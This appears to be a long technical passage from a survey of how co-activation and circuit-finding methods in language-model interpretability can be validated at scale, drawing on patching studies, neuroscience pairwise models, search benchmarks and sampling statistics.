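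In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches of the same Pythia model return different circuits that work almost equally well, which fits this picture. A co-activation method that does well on IOI in a small model would probably be applied to much the same algorithm in a model 17 times as large. But it would have to find more heads, and different ones, so its recall would need to be measured again.

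Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the weakest model eventually performed about equally well on them. They warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions. They tested performance on models of up to 12 billion parameters but did not look for circuits in the two largest, because that would have taken too much computation.

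### Fast causal estimates against exhaustive ones

Work on causal effects comes closest to testing approximate against exact co-activation at several model sizes. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the loss changes. An exhaustive search repeats this for every component at every token. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token.

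Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − original activation) × gradient of the loss.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution patching with exhaustive patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Short prompts kept the exhaustive search small enough to run. Pythia-12B has about 740,000 neurons, so a seven-token prompt asking for Barcelona's country has about five million combinations of neuron and token position.

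They scored each method by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Confirming a candidate takes one pass, so a false positive wastes little computation, but finding a missed component could require checking all the others. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. It was only somewhat less effective when they replaced the corrupted prompt with unrelated text.

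It missed important components for two reasons:

- **Saturated attention.** When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes have almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even if the corrupted value would move the attention elsewhere. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the later steps, mostly fixes this.
- **Cancellation.** A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers. A small error in one of them then makes the estimated total far too small. The remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

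Kramár and colleagues also calculated the largest single-component effect that the improved method could plausibly have missed. To do this, they set aside the 1,024 components with the highest estimates and patched random subsets of the rest.

This is good evidence that researchers can validate a fast method at 12 billion parameters, but it is weaker evidence about co-activation methods. The errors of attribution patching come from nonlinear steps found in models of every size, so there is no obvious reason for the errors to grow with the number of components. The errors of sampling and sketching, however, do depend on the number of pairs. Kramár and colleagues expect their results to hold for other model families, but they don't rule out different behaviour in the largest models.

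### Correlation graphs up to 14 billion parameters

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, measured co-activation directly in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. They ran passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens through the models and computed the Pearson correlation for every pair of "neurons" in a layer, where a neuron is one coordinate of the residual stream. Pythia-160M has 768 of these coordinates and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so even the largest matrix has only about 13 million distinct pairs.

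They then trained a small network to predict the language model's perplexity on a passage, using the passage's correlation matrix. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability. On new passages, the correlations explained 91 per cent of the variance for GPT-2, 89 per cent for Pythia-160M and 91 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The same kind of predictor explained about 40 per cent when it used the activations instead.

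Removing the weakest 90 per cent of connections made little difference. When only 1 per cent of connections remained, the correlations still explained more than 60 per cent of the variance. Zheng and colleagues used similarly thinned graphs for six larger models, up to Qwen2.5-14B, and the best result was again above 91 per cent.

A small share of strong correlations carries much of the information about perplexity, and the relationship holds from millions to billions of parameters. This doesn't show that an approximate method could find those correlations, because Zheng and colleagues computed all the correlations before applying a threshold to remove the weak ones. The 1 per cent result therefore reduces the computation needed for the predictor but not for the correlation matrix. Many of the discarded values were probably noise, since a correlation between unrelated units has a standard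 error of 0.03 to 0.06 on passages this short.

Perplexity is also a very broad target. A repetitive passage is easy to predict and probably makes the activations of many units rise and fall together, so the correlations could reflect only the repetition in the text and provide no evidence about a circuit.

Their ablations give more direct evidence about mechanism. The researchers set 1 per cent of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, but zeroing the best-connected ones lowered it by 45.4 per cent in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. That drop grew steadily with model size, reaching 69.8 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model.

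The effect looks stronger in larger models, possibly only because they started with higher scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent, and all five models may have dropped to that level. If the reported drops are relative, a fall from 46 per cent to 25 per cent counts as 45 per cent, and a fall from 83 to 25 counts as 70. In the two smallest Qwen models tested, nearly 40 of the 50 best-connected coordinates were the same for every passage. These coordinates seem to matter for everything the model does, so they are poor evidence that correlations identify particular mechanisms.

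### Rankings that changed with size

Researchers often run a small test to choose which of several methods to use on a large model. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them on eight measures. For one measure, they started with a classifier that was meant to identify a person's profession but had learned to rely partly on the person's gender. They then ablated a small number of SAE features linked to gender and checked whether the classifier improved.

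SAEs that learn broad and narrow features together did clearly better than other designs on this test in Gemma-2-2B, but showed no such advantage in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues used Gemma for their main comparisons and suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. If so, tests on a small model can fail to separate good methods from bad ones because the model lacks the structure the methods are supposed to find.

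Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found a case in which the best method for detecting a concept changed as the number of concepts grew. They generated artificial activations by mixing a known set of concepts, only a few of them active at a time, into fewer dimensions than there were concepts. They compared several detection methods, varying the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000.

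The test data contained combinations of concepts that were missing from the training data. For example, concept 1 might always occur with concept 2 in training and with concept 3 in the test. A classifier that had learned to detect concept 2 instead of concept 1 would fail the test. Interpreting co-activation carries the same risk, because two concepts that always occur together in a sample are hard to tell apart.

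DL-FISTA, a method that learns a dictionary and solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, performed best with up to 500 concepts. Its accuracy on new combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. It fell behind with more concepts, and at 10,000 the correlation between the concepts it recovered and the true ones was only about 0.3.

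When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the same procedure the true dictionary, accuracy stayed at about 0.97 however many concepts there were. The failure therefore came from learning the dictionary and might shrink with more data. With 100 concepts, increasing the training set to 1,000 samples raised the correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98. But a researcher who tested only up to 500 concepts would have recommended a method that is outperformed at 10,000.

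On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, DL-FISTA again did best, though its lead over the linear classifier was very small. It averaged 95.8 per cent on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6 per cent for the linear classifier and 94.6 per cent for an SAE. These tasks didn't hold back any combinations of concepts, so they can't show whether the result on artificial data applies to language models.

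### Do clusters shrink in wider dictionaries?

Clarke and colleagues found that clusters of co-occurring SAE features become smaller and rarer as the dictionary gets wider. They did not vary the model, but larger models usually get wider dictionaries, so clusters found in a small study might not exist in a large one.

A real decline has a plausible explanation. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a feature for "some of" and another for "all of" that fire together on phrases such as "most of". Their relative strength varies with the quantity, so "many of" activates the first more strongly and "almost all of" the second. A wider dictionary might have a separate feature for "most of", and the other two might then fire together less often. Clarke and colleagues find the trend reassuring because it suggests that researchers can interpret most features in wide dictionaries one at a time.

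Rare features could explain part of the trend. Features in the widest dictionary fire together by chance so rarely that sampling noise could hide a modest excess over that rate, which would be clear in the narrowest dictionary. Features that never fire in the sample also count as isolated, and wide dictionaries tend to have more of them.

However, sampling can't explain a loss of strong links between average features, because those pairs would still fire together hundreds of times. The limit of 200 features per cluster, which Clarke and colleagues applied at every width, may matter more. Suppose the links between features were random. With 768 features, the largest cluster would reach 200 when the average feature had about 1.2 links. With 49,152 features, it would reach 200 at about 0.8 links. The average cluster, excluding isolated features, would therefore shrink from about six features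 to between three and four, even though the links were random at both widths.

This shows that the procedure would produce a decline even without any change in how features relate to one another. Real links are not random, so the reported decline is not necessarily an artefact. A better comparison would use the same number of links per feature at every width, and more tokens for the wider dictionaries.

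### Why a good fit to a few units proves little

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they could record only small groups of neurons. Several teams described the activity of about ten neurons almost perfectly with a pairwise model, the same Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues fitted to SAE features. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009) showed in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems* that this model would have fitted such small groups well almost regardless of their true structure, so the good fits gave little support to the idea that pairs would be enough to describe whole brain circuits.

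The standard score compares two distances from the true distribution of on–off patterns: that of the pairwise model, and that of a model in which all neurons are independent:

G = 1 − (distance of pairwise model) / (distance of independent model).

A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means that the pairwise model is no better than independence. Let m be the number of neurons multiplied by the average probability that a neuron fires in a short time bin. This is the average number of neurons active at once. The independent model's error comes mainly from pairs and grows as m². The pairwise model gets the pairs right, so its error comes mainly from triples and grows as m³. Dividing one by the other gives

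G ≈ 1 − c·m,

where c depends on the strength of the correlations and not on the number of neurons. When m is well below 1, G is close to 1 even if the neurons interact in threes. Roudi and colleagues confirmed this on simulated neurons with built-in three-way interactions.

A pairwise model can do well on a small group of neurons because three are hardly ever active together. If ten neurons fire independently, each in 1 per cent of bins, an average of 0.1 are active per bin. At least three fire at once in only about one bin in 9,000, so a model that gets triples wrong makes almost no errors. With 1,000 such neurons, ten are active in an average bin, and they form 120 triples. Results for the ten neurons therefore can't show whether a pairwise model would work for the 1,000.

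*The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) tested the argument on recordings from rats, in groups of up to 100 neurons. A neuron fired in roughly one in ten of the 20-millisecond bins, so m reached 1 at about ten neurons. G was excellent for the smallest groups, fell to about 0.2 at around 40 neurons and then levelled off. Extrapolating from 40 neurons to 100 would therefore have worked, but extrapolating from the smallest groups would have been badly wrong. For some larger groups, the pairwise model still predicted three-way correlations well despite a low G, so whether the model is judged to hold also depends on the score used.

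Larger groups also make the model harder to fit. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that a standard fitting method breaks down at roughly 50 neurons, and that the breakdown can go unnoticed. The fitted model predicts a second state, with up to 90 per cent of the neurons active, that never occurs in the data.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

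For SAE features, m is the average number of active features per token. In the dictionary that Li and colleagues used, m is 41, so a good pairwise fit would be informative if it covered the whole dictionary, but not if it covered only a small part. Nine features that fire as often as the average one have an m of only 0.02, and it takes about 400 to reach 1. Concluding that pairs are enough for the whole dictionary because an Ising model fits a few sparse features would be the mistake that Roudi and colleagues describe.

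Xu's study of attention heads doesn't have this problem. Each head is "on" in half of the texts by definition, so m is already 5 for a group of ten heads. Counting by passage instead of by token also raises m.

The argument doesn't affect the correlation matrix. The correlation between two units is the same whether a study includes ten other units or ten million, so a test on a small group of units can still show how accurately a method estimates correlations among those units. But it can't show whether pairwise correlations leave out anything important in the full model, such as a unit that depends on the exclusive-or of two others.

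Interpretability researchers can also observe every unit in an open model and choose groups large enough for m to exceed 1, whereas neuroscientists in 2009 could record only about 100 neurons at a time.

Roudi and colleagues describe an exception in some recordings from the retina, where each neuron interacts only with its immediate neighbours. The relevant quantity is then the number of neighbours multiplied by the firing probability. This stays the same as the group grows, and the pairwise model still worked for more than 100 neurons. Results from small groups of SAE features might also carry over to larger groups if each feature had only a few direct partners. Researchers can't assume this in advance, because the purpose of a co-activation study is to find those partners.

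### From toy networks to a language model

Mayner's work for Goodfire is the only cited work that tests co-activation first on toy networks with known mechanisms and then on a language model. The language model had 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 Small. Nobody knows its true mechanisms, so Mayner could no longer score the groups with the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

The new measure was how much masking changed the model's next-token predictions. Each method sorted the model's subcomponents into 1,024 clusters, and Mayner then masked part of the model cluster by cluster. The score combines the changes in predictions for different amounts of masking, and lower is better. Mayner fixed the procedure before calculating any test results and used four sets of clusters, with 196 test sequences for each.

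| Affinity | ARI, toy checkpoints | Extra damage compared with co-activation, 67M model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous co-activation | 0.992 | 0 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.0109 |
| Tangent-field | 0.211 | 0.0129 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.0113 |
| Identity-G control | −0.021 | 0.0070 |

Co-activation also ranked first on the language model, and none of the confidence intervals for its lead came near zero. The identity-G control came second, though it had been last on the toy networks, where K-FAC was a distant second. Either the toy ranking below first place didn't carry over, or the two metrics measure different things.

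The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer. Mayner's co-activation statistic is based on causal importance, so it already contains information about whether the model's output survives a subcomponent's removal. The new metric measures almost exactly that, whereas the ARI compared the groups with labels derived separately from the weights. The statistic's better result on the new metric shows that these clusters are useful for simplifying the model, a weaker claim than that they are its mechanisms.

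Mayner also tested two behaviours, closing a bracket and choosing the right possessive pronoun. Ablating the co-activation clusters left the correct token about 1,600 to 4,200 times less probable than ablating the K-FAC or tangent-field clusters did. However, it also disturbed unrelated predictions more, so some of these clusters may matter for the two behaviours because they affect nearly all of the model's predictions.

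Two planned checks produced no result. Randomly shuffled clusters couldn't be scored over the same range of masking, so the main comparison has no random baseline. A test of how clusters interact needed 256 matched pairs, but the co-activation clusters yielded none. The text collection also had no document labels, so passages from one document could have been in both the validation and test sets.

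### How large were the largest tests?

Dravid and colleagues correlated neurons across different models of up to about 30 billion parameters, the largest size in any of these comparisons. The largest model used for correlations within a single model is Qwen2.5-14B. The tests that come closest to validating a co-activation method used much smaller models.

| What researchers compared | Largest model | Study |
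|---|---|---|
| Exact neuron correlations between different models | 30 billion parameters | Dravid and colleagues |
| Correlations within a model and its perplexity | 14 billion | Zheng and colleagues |
| Fast causal estimates and exhaustive patching | 12 billion | Kramár and colleagues |
| The steps of the IOI algorithm at different sizes | 2.8 billion | Tigges and colleagues |
| Co-occurring codes and a human-found circuit | 124 million (GPT-2 Small) | O'Neill and Bui |
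| Co-activation clusters and rival clusters, by damage | 67 million | Mayner |
| Co-activation clusters and known mechanisms | Toy networks | Mayner |
| Sketched or hashed co-activation and the exact matrix | No published test on a transformer found | — |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 90 times as many as the largest model in the table and 200 times as many as Qwen2.5-14B. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, while the Pythia and Qwen2.5 models in these tests are dense. Xu's test on OLMoE is the only cited ablation of a co-activation cluster in a mixture-of-experts model, and it did not confirm that the cluster was a circuit.

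## How can an estimate be checked inside a large model?

A tester can check a method's estimates on a large model by computing part of the co-activation matrix exactly and comparing the estimates with that part. This works at any model size because each entry depends only on the activations of two units. But the choice of which part to compute matters a great deal.

### Blocks and rows

Suppose a model has 10 million units and each has exactly one strong partner. Its units form 50 trillion pairs, of which 5 million are strong. Computing every pair among 1,000 randomly chosen units takes 499,500 comparisons. But each unit's partner is very unlikely to be among the other 999, so this block of the matrix contains an average of 0.05 strong pairs. About 19 in 20 such blocks contain none and can't be used to measure recall.

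Alternatively, the tester can compare the 1,000 units with all 10 million, which gives 1,000 complete rows of the matrix. This takes 10 billion comparisons and finds all 1,000 partners. The running totals take up 40 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large processor.

Rows give each sampled unit's complete list of partners. The same ten billion comparisons could instead cover every pair in a block of 141,000 units, which would also contain about 1,000 strong pairs, but any given partner of a unit would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of being in the block. If units had ten partners each, the block would rarely include more than one of a unit's partners, so the tester couldn't measure how much of a unit's group the method recovers.

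Rows also cope better with units that have very many partners. Klusowski and Wu (2018), in *Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling*, worked out how many units each design needs in order to estimate the number of links in a network. If there are m links, no unit has more than d of them, and the permitted relative error is ε, two quantities matter:

1/(ε√m) and d/(ε²m).

Block sampling compares the sampled units with one another, while row sampling compares each sampled unit with every unit in the model. With 5 million strong pairs, one partner per unit and a 10 per cent error, a block needs about 45,000 units and rows need about 200, ignoring constant factors. Both take one or two billion comparisons. If some units have up to 10,000 partners, a block needs 2 million units and 2 trillion comparisons in the worst case, while rows need 45,000 units and 450 billion comparisons. This case is realistic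 because features that fire almost everywhere are common in co-activation data.

At the speed assumed earlier for the full table, one processor could compute 1,000 rows for the 6.7 million neurons of Llama 3 405B over 100 million tokens in under four hours. Running the model on that much text would take the same processor about nine days. The check therefore adds little computing time if the tester does it while the model is already running to produce the approximate estimate.

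The check takes even less computation when the data are sparse. Dai and colleagues did not measure recall on the DNA dataset, but computing exact rows for 1,000 random features would have taken only about 110 million multiplications, compared with roughly 930 billion for all the pairs that occur together. Reading the 64-gigabyte dataset would probably have taken longer than the arithmetic.

### From rows to a recall estimate

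The tester computes the rows on the same text that the method used, lists every partner above the chosen cutoff, and counts how many of them the method reported. If it reported 950 of 1,000, the estimated recall is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The margin depends on the number of sampled partners and hardly at all on the size of the model. A model with ten times as many units needs ten times as many comparisons for the same precision, whereas the full matrix would need a hundred times as many.

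This margin is valid only if the 1,000 outcomes are independent. If the sample consists of 100 units with ten partners each, and the method tends to find all of a unit's partners or none, the true margin is closer to the margin for 100 outcomes, which is 4.3 points. The tester can avoid the problem by calculating recall for each unit and basing the margin on how much those figures vary.

When the method finds every sampled partner, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The usual substitute is the rule of three, under which no misses in n trials means the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For n = 1,000 the limit is 0.3 per cent, because a method with that miss rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding all 1,000 partners. In the example, this limit still allows up to 15,000 missed pairs in the whole model.

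Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using such a limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations, where it can backfire. They prefer to combine the data with whatever else is known about the rate. A test on a small model could supply some of that knowledge, but only for errors that grow predictably with model size.

### How search benchmarks do it

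Developers of nearest-neighbour search have checked their methods this way for years. They need to find the stored vectors closest to a query, and exact search is too slow for everyday use. *Results of the NeurIPS'21 Challenge on Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Simhadri, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with six datasets of a billion vectors each. For every dataset, the organisers supplied at least 10,000 queries with the exact 100 nearest neighbours of each, and withheld an equally large set for the final evaluation. Checking 10,000 queries against a billion vectors takes 10 trillion comparisons, while comparing every pair of vectors would take 50,000 times as many.

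On most datasets, the main score was recall, the share of the ten true nearest neighbours that appeared among the ten results. The organisers also published exact neighbours for the first 10 million and 100 million vectors, so developers could measure how recall changed as the same collection grew. A co-activation study could copy this by running its method on nested subsets of one model's units. That would separate the effect of having more units from the other differences between a small model and a large one.

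The results also depend heavily on the choice of queries. In the track with the least memory, the baseline method found between 63 and 73 per cent of the neighbours on four datasets but only 7 per cent on a fifth, where the queries came from text and the stored vectors from images. Units drawn at random from the model avoid this mismatch, unlike units that a researcher picked because they looked interesting.

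Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, object to recall as the main score because it counts a near-tie as a complete miss. They propose dividing each returned neighbour's distance by the true neighbour's distance, averaging these ratios and inverting the result, so that 1 is perfect. In their image-classification tests, the share of neighbours with the correct label barely changed when recall fell to 0.4. The new score followed that share much more closely than recall did.

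For co-activation, where the squared distance between two units is 2 − 2r, this score would be far too lenient. If a unit's true partner has a correlation of 0.1 and the method returns an unrelated unit instead, the score is still 0.95. It is better to compare correlations directly, by reporting the mean exact correlation of the returned partners next to that of the true ones. A small gap with low recall means that the method often returns the wrong units, but ones with correlations close to those of the true partners. That may be harmless for a rough grouping, but not if the identity of the partner matters.

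### Rare units and averages

Average recall can be high even when a method finds none of the true neighbours for some queries. In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two search systems with an average recall of 0.9 on the same data. The first found none of the true neighbours for 4.8 per cent of queries, while the second had a recall below 0.1 for only 0.9 per cent. When a language model used the search results to answer questions, the first system needed an average recall of 0.96 to match the accuracy the second achieved at 0.90. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of queries whose recall reaches a stated minimum. The equivalent for co-activation is the share of units for which the method finds, say, at least half the partners.

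In a co-activation study, the failures are likely to be among rarely active units, and a uniform sample contains few of them. Researchers can instead divide the units into groups by how often they fire, sample each group separately, and weight the results by group size to get the overall figure. The table shows a hypothetical method that does badly on rare units, tested on 1,000 units. Each sampled unit has one partner, and the 95 per cent margins are approximate and in percentage points.

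| Units | Share of model | True recall | Uniform sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 99% | 900 units, ±0.7 | 400 units, ±1.0 |
| Uncommon | 9% | 90% | 90 units, ±6 | 300 units, ±3 |
| Rare | 1% | 20% | 10 units, ±25 | 300 units, ±5 |
| All | 100% | 97.4% | 1,000 units, ±1.0 | 1,000 units, ±0.9 |

The method misses four in five partners of rare units, even though its overall recall is 97.4 per cent. The uniform sample contains only ten rare units in which to detect this. The stratified sample measures recall for rare units well, and estimates overall recall as well as the uniform sample does. It requires firing rates in advance, but a short run on part of the text can provide them for all but the rarest units.

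### The trap of testing on known pairs

Precision is easier to check, since the tester can draw pairs from the method's list and recompute them exactly. Using a set of pairs already known to be related instead can make a bad method look nearly perfect. Suppose a method reports all 5 million strong pairs in the model and 5 million false ones, so its precision is 50 per cent. A tester takes 500 known pairs and looks only at what the method reported among those 1,000 units. The tester finds all 500 true pairs but an average of only 0.05 false pairs, because nearly all false pairs include a unit outside the set. The apparent precision is 99.99 per cent.

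Binette, York and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, found this problem in software that decides which patents belong to the same inventor. In their demonstration, the true precision was 52 per cent, but estimates based on all the patents of a sample of inventors were usually close to 100 per cent and never below 80. They correct for how the sample was drawn and for links that lead outside it. They collected suitable data with the same design as computing complete rows, picking patent records at random and having staff search the full database for every patent by the same inventor.

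### Inserting pairs with a known correlation

Rows measure recall for the strong pairs a model happens to contain. A tester can insert artificial units before running the method to find out whether it would detect a pair with a correlation of 0.3 that fires only 200 times.

For neurons, the tester takes the activations x of a real unit and the activations y of another one, shifted by a number of documents so that the two are unrelated. After scaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the artificial unit

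r·x + √(1 − r²)·y

has a correlation of r with the real one. For sparse features, the artificial unit can copy a share s of a real feature's firings and take the rest from a shifted feature that fires equally often, which gives a phi coefficient of about s.

Testing four correlation strengths at five firing rates, with 500 artificial units for each combination, takes 10,000 artificial units. In a model with 10 million units, these add only 0.2 per cent more pairs, so they hardly crowd a sketch. The margin of error on recall for each combination is at most 4.4 percentage points.

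Astronomers used this approach to test the software that searched for planets in data from the Kepler space telescope, which recorded the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) put 146,295 simulated planets into the real pixel data, one per star, and ran the software as usual. It recovered 45,281, or 31 per cent. That average means little because many of the signals were deliberately made too weak to detect. For strong signals, the software found 95 to 96 per cent of planets with orbits of up to 300 days but only 87 to 91 per cent of those with longer orbits. Christiansen and colleagues advise researchers to use the rate for the range they are studying, not the overall average.

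The stage at which the signals go in also matters. Christiansen and colleagues inserted theirs before the software turned pixels into brightness curves, so the test included losses at that step. Other Kepler tests inserted signals later, which took less computation and allowed about 600,000 trials on each of roughly 100 stars. In a co-activation study, the artificial units should go in before scaling and thresholding. With ASCS, they must also be present from the first token, because the method may drop a pair early in the run.

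A tester can measure approximation error on inserted pairs of artificial units because their exact correlations are known. These pairs don't measure precision, but the tester can also add unrelated artificial units and count the false partners the method reports for them. Inserted pairs may be easier to find than natural pairs. Real units often belong to groups of similar units, which can push a true partner off the list of candidates, while an artificial unit has one partner and no similar alternatives unless the tester adds some.

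Interpretability researchers more often replace all the activations with artificial ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses *SynthSAEBench-16k*, a test model that generates activations from 16,384 known features with built-in correlations and a hierarchy. The correct answer is known for every feature, but the designer also has to invent the background. Inserting units into the large model preserves its own weak correlations, which cause most of the error in a sketch of dense neurons.

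### Splitting the text

None of these checks detects sampling error, because they compare the method with exact values on the same text. To measure it, the tester can split the set of documents in half and compute the estimates separately on each half. Each document has to stay whole, because the two estimates agree too closely if tokens from one document end up in both halves.

For an exact correlation, each half has a standard error √2 times that of the full text, so the difference between the halves is typically twice the full-text error. If the halves typically differ by 0.04, the full-text estimates have a standard error of about 0.02. The tester can also use the halves to find pairs that ranked high by luck. To do this, the tester selects the strongest pairs in one half and recomputes their correlations in the other, where the lucky ones fall back towards zero.

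With a sketch, the outcome also depends on the hash functions:

| The two estimates use | What makes them disagree |
|---|---|
| Different documents, exact computation | Sampling error |
| The same documents, different hash functions | Collisions |
| Different documents, the same hash functions | Sampling error and the random part of collision noise |
| Different documents, different hash functions | Sampling error and all collision noise |

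If both halves use the same hash functions, a pair shares its buckets with the same other pairs each time, so any real correlations among those pairs add the same error to both estimates. The estimates can then agree closely and both be wrong. Repeating the estimate on the same data with different hash functions exposes this error without any exact computation. If two such estimates typically differ by 0.13, each is off by about 0.09.

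Agreement between halves understates the reliability of the full result, because each half has only half the data. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, corrects for this with the standard Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which turns a correlation of 0.60 between halves into 0.75 for the full data.

Comparisons between models also need equal amounts of text. Otherwise, a model could look more stable only because the researchers had more data for it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures how much circuits from two halves of the data overlap, using the same number of examples for every model on a given task. It also reports the overlap expected by chance, which was below 7 per cent.

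Larger models may need more text. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated circuit searches on resampled data and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 between the resulting circuits, which were markedly less stable in larger models. That result concerns causal scores for connections rather than co-activation, but it is a good reason not to reuse a sample size from a small model.

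Two halves of one text collection also lack the same kinds of text, so comparing them can't show whether an estimate holds elsewhere. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) therefore compares rankings of SAE features across collections on different topics. If the rankings from the two halves of each collection correlate at r₁ and r₂, even a ranking that didn't depend on the topic would correlate at only about √(r₁r₂) between collections. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation between collections reached most of that maximum. The same comparison for co-activation would show whether a pair of features is related in general or only in certain kinds of text, such as news articles.

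### Why a circuit still needs an intervention

If an artificial unit has a correlation of 0.8 with a real one, a good method will report the pair, even though the artificial unit influences nothing in the model. Finding inserted pairs therefore isn't evidence that a method finds circuits. Agreement between halves of the text sample isn't evidence of this either, because two features that respond to the same word will fire together in any sample.

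In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, for example, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked SAE features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. The association with reasoning was real and would probably have replicated on new text, but many of the features were sensitive to particular words.

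Changing the input in this way tests what a feature responds to, but testing whether a group of units performs a computation requires changing the units themselves, with random groups from the same layers as a control. A large model may yield too many groups to ablate them all, but sampling works here too. If ablating 120 of 200 randomly chosen groups does more damage than ablating their controls, about 60 per cent of all reported groups would pass the test, give or take 7 points. Testing a random sample is more informative than ablating only the most promising group. Fast causal estimates such as AtP* can help to choose further candidates, but those still need to be tested directly.

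Noise also affects this comparison. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measures each attention head's ablation effect on two halves of the text and treats the effects as reliable if the halves correlate at 0.6 or more, and as unresolvable below 0.3. If the ablation effects have a reliability of 0.45 and the co-activation scores 0.80, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only about 0.6. A weak observed correlation between co-activation and ablation therefore does not prove that the two are unrelated.

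### What access the checks need

All of this requires more than a service that returns text. The table gives the minimum for each check.

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Complete rows for sampled units | Activations of every unit while the model reads the text |
| Inserted pairs | The same activations, and control over what goes into the method |
| Split text | Separate estimates for each half |
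| Ablation | The ability to change activations during a run |
| Gradient-based causal estimates | Activations and a backward pass through the model |

Anyone with the hardware can do all five checks on an open-weight model. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer, though they don't necessarily need the weights. The developer could run the model on its own machines and give outsiders the activations, or let them submit ablations and see the results. For the split-text check, the two lists of estimated correlations would be enough.

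If the developer runs the row check itself, someone else should choose the sampled units, and only after the developer has submitted its list of pairs. Otherwise the developer could tune the method to the sample. The search competition held back its final queries for the same reason. Choosing the units late means running the model again, unless someone has stored all the activations. A second run of Llama 3 405B on 100 million tokens would take a little over two hours on a hundred processors. Outsiders would still have to trust that the activations came from the stated model and text.
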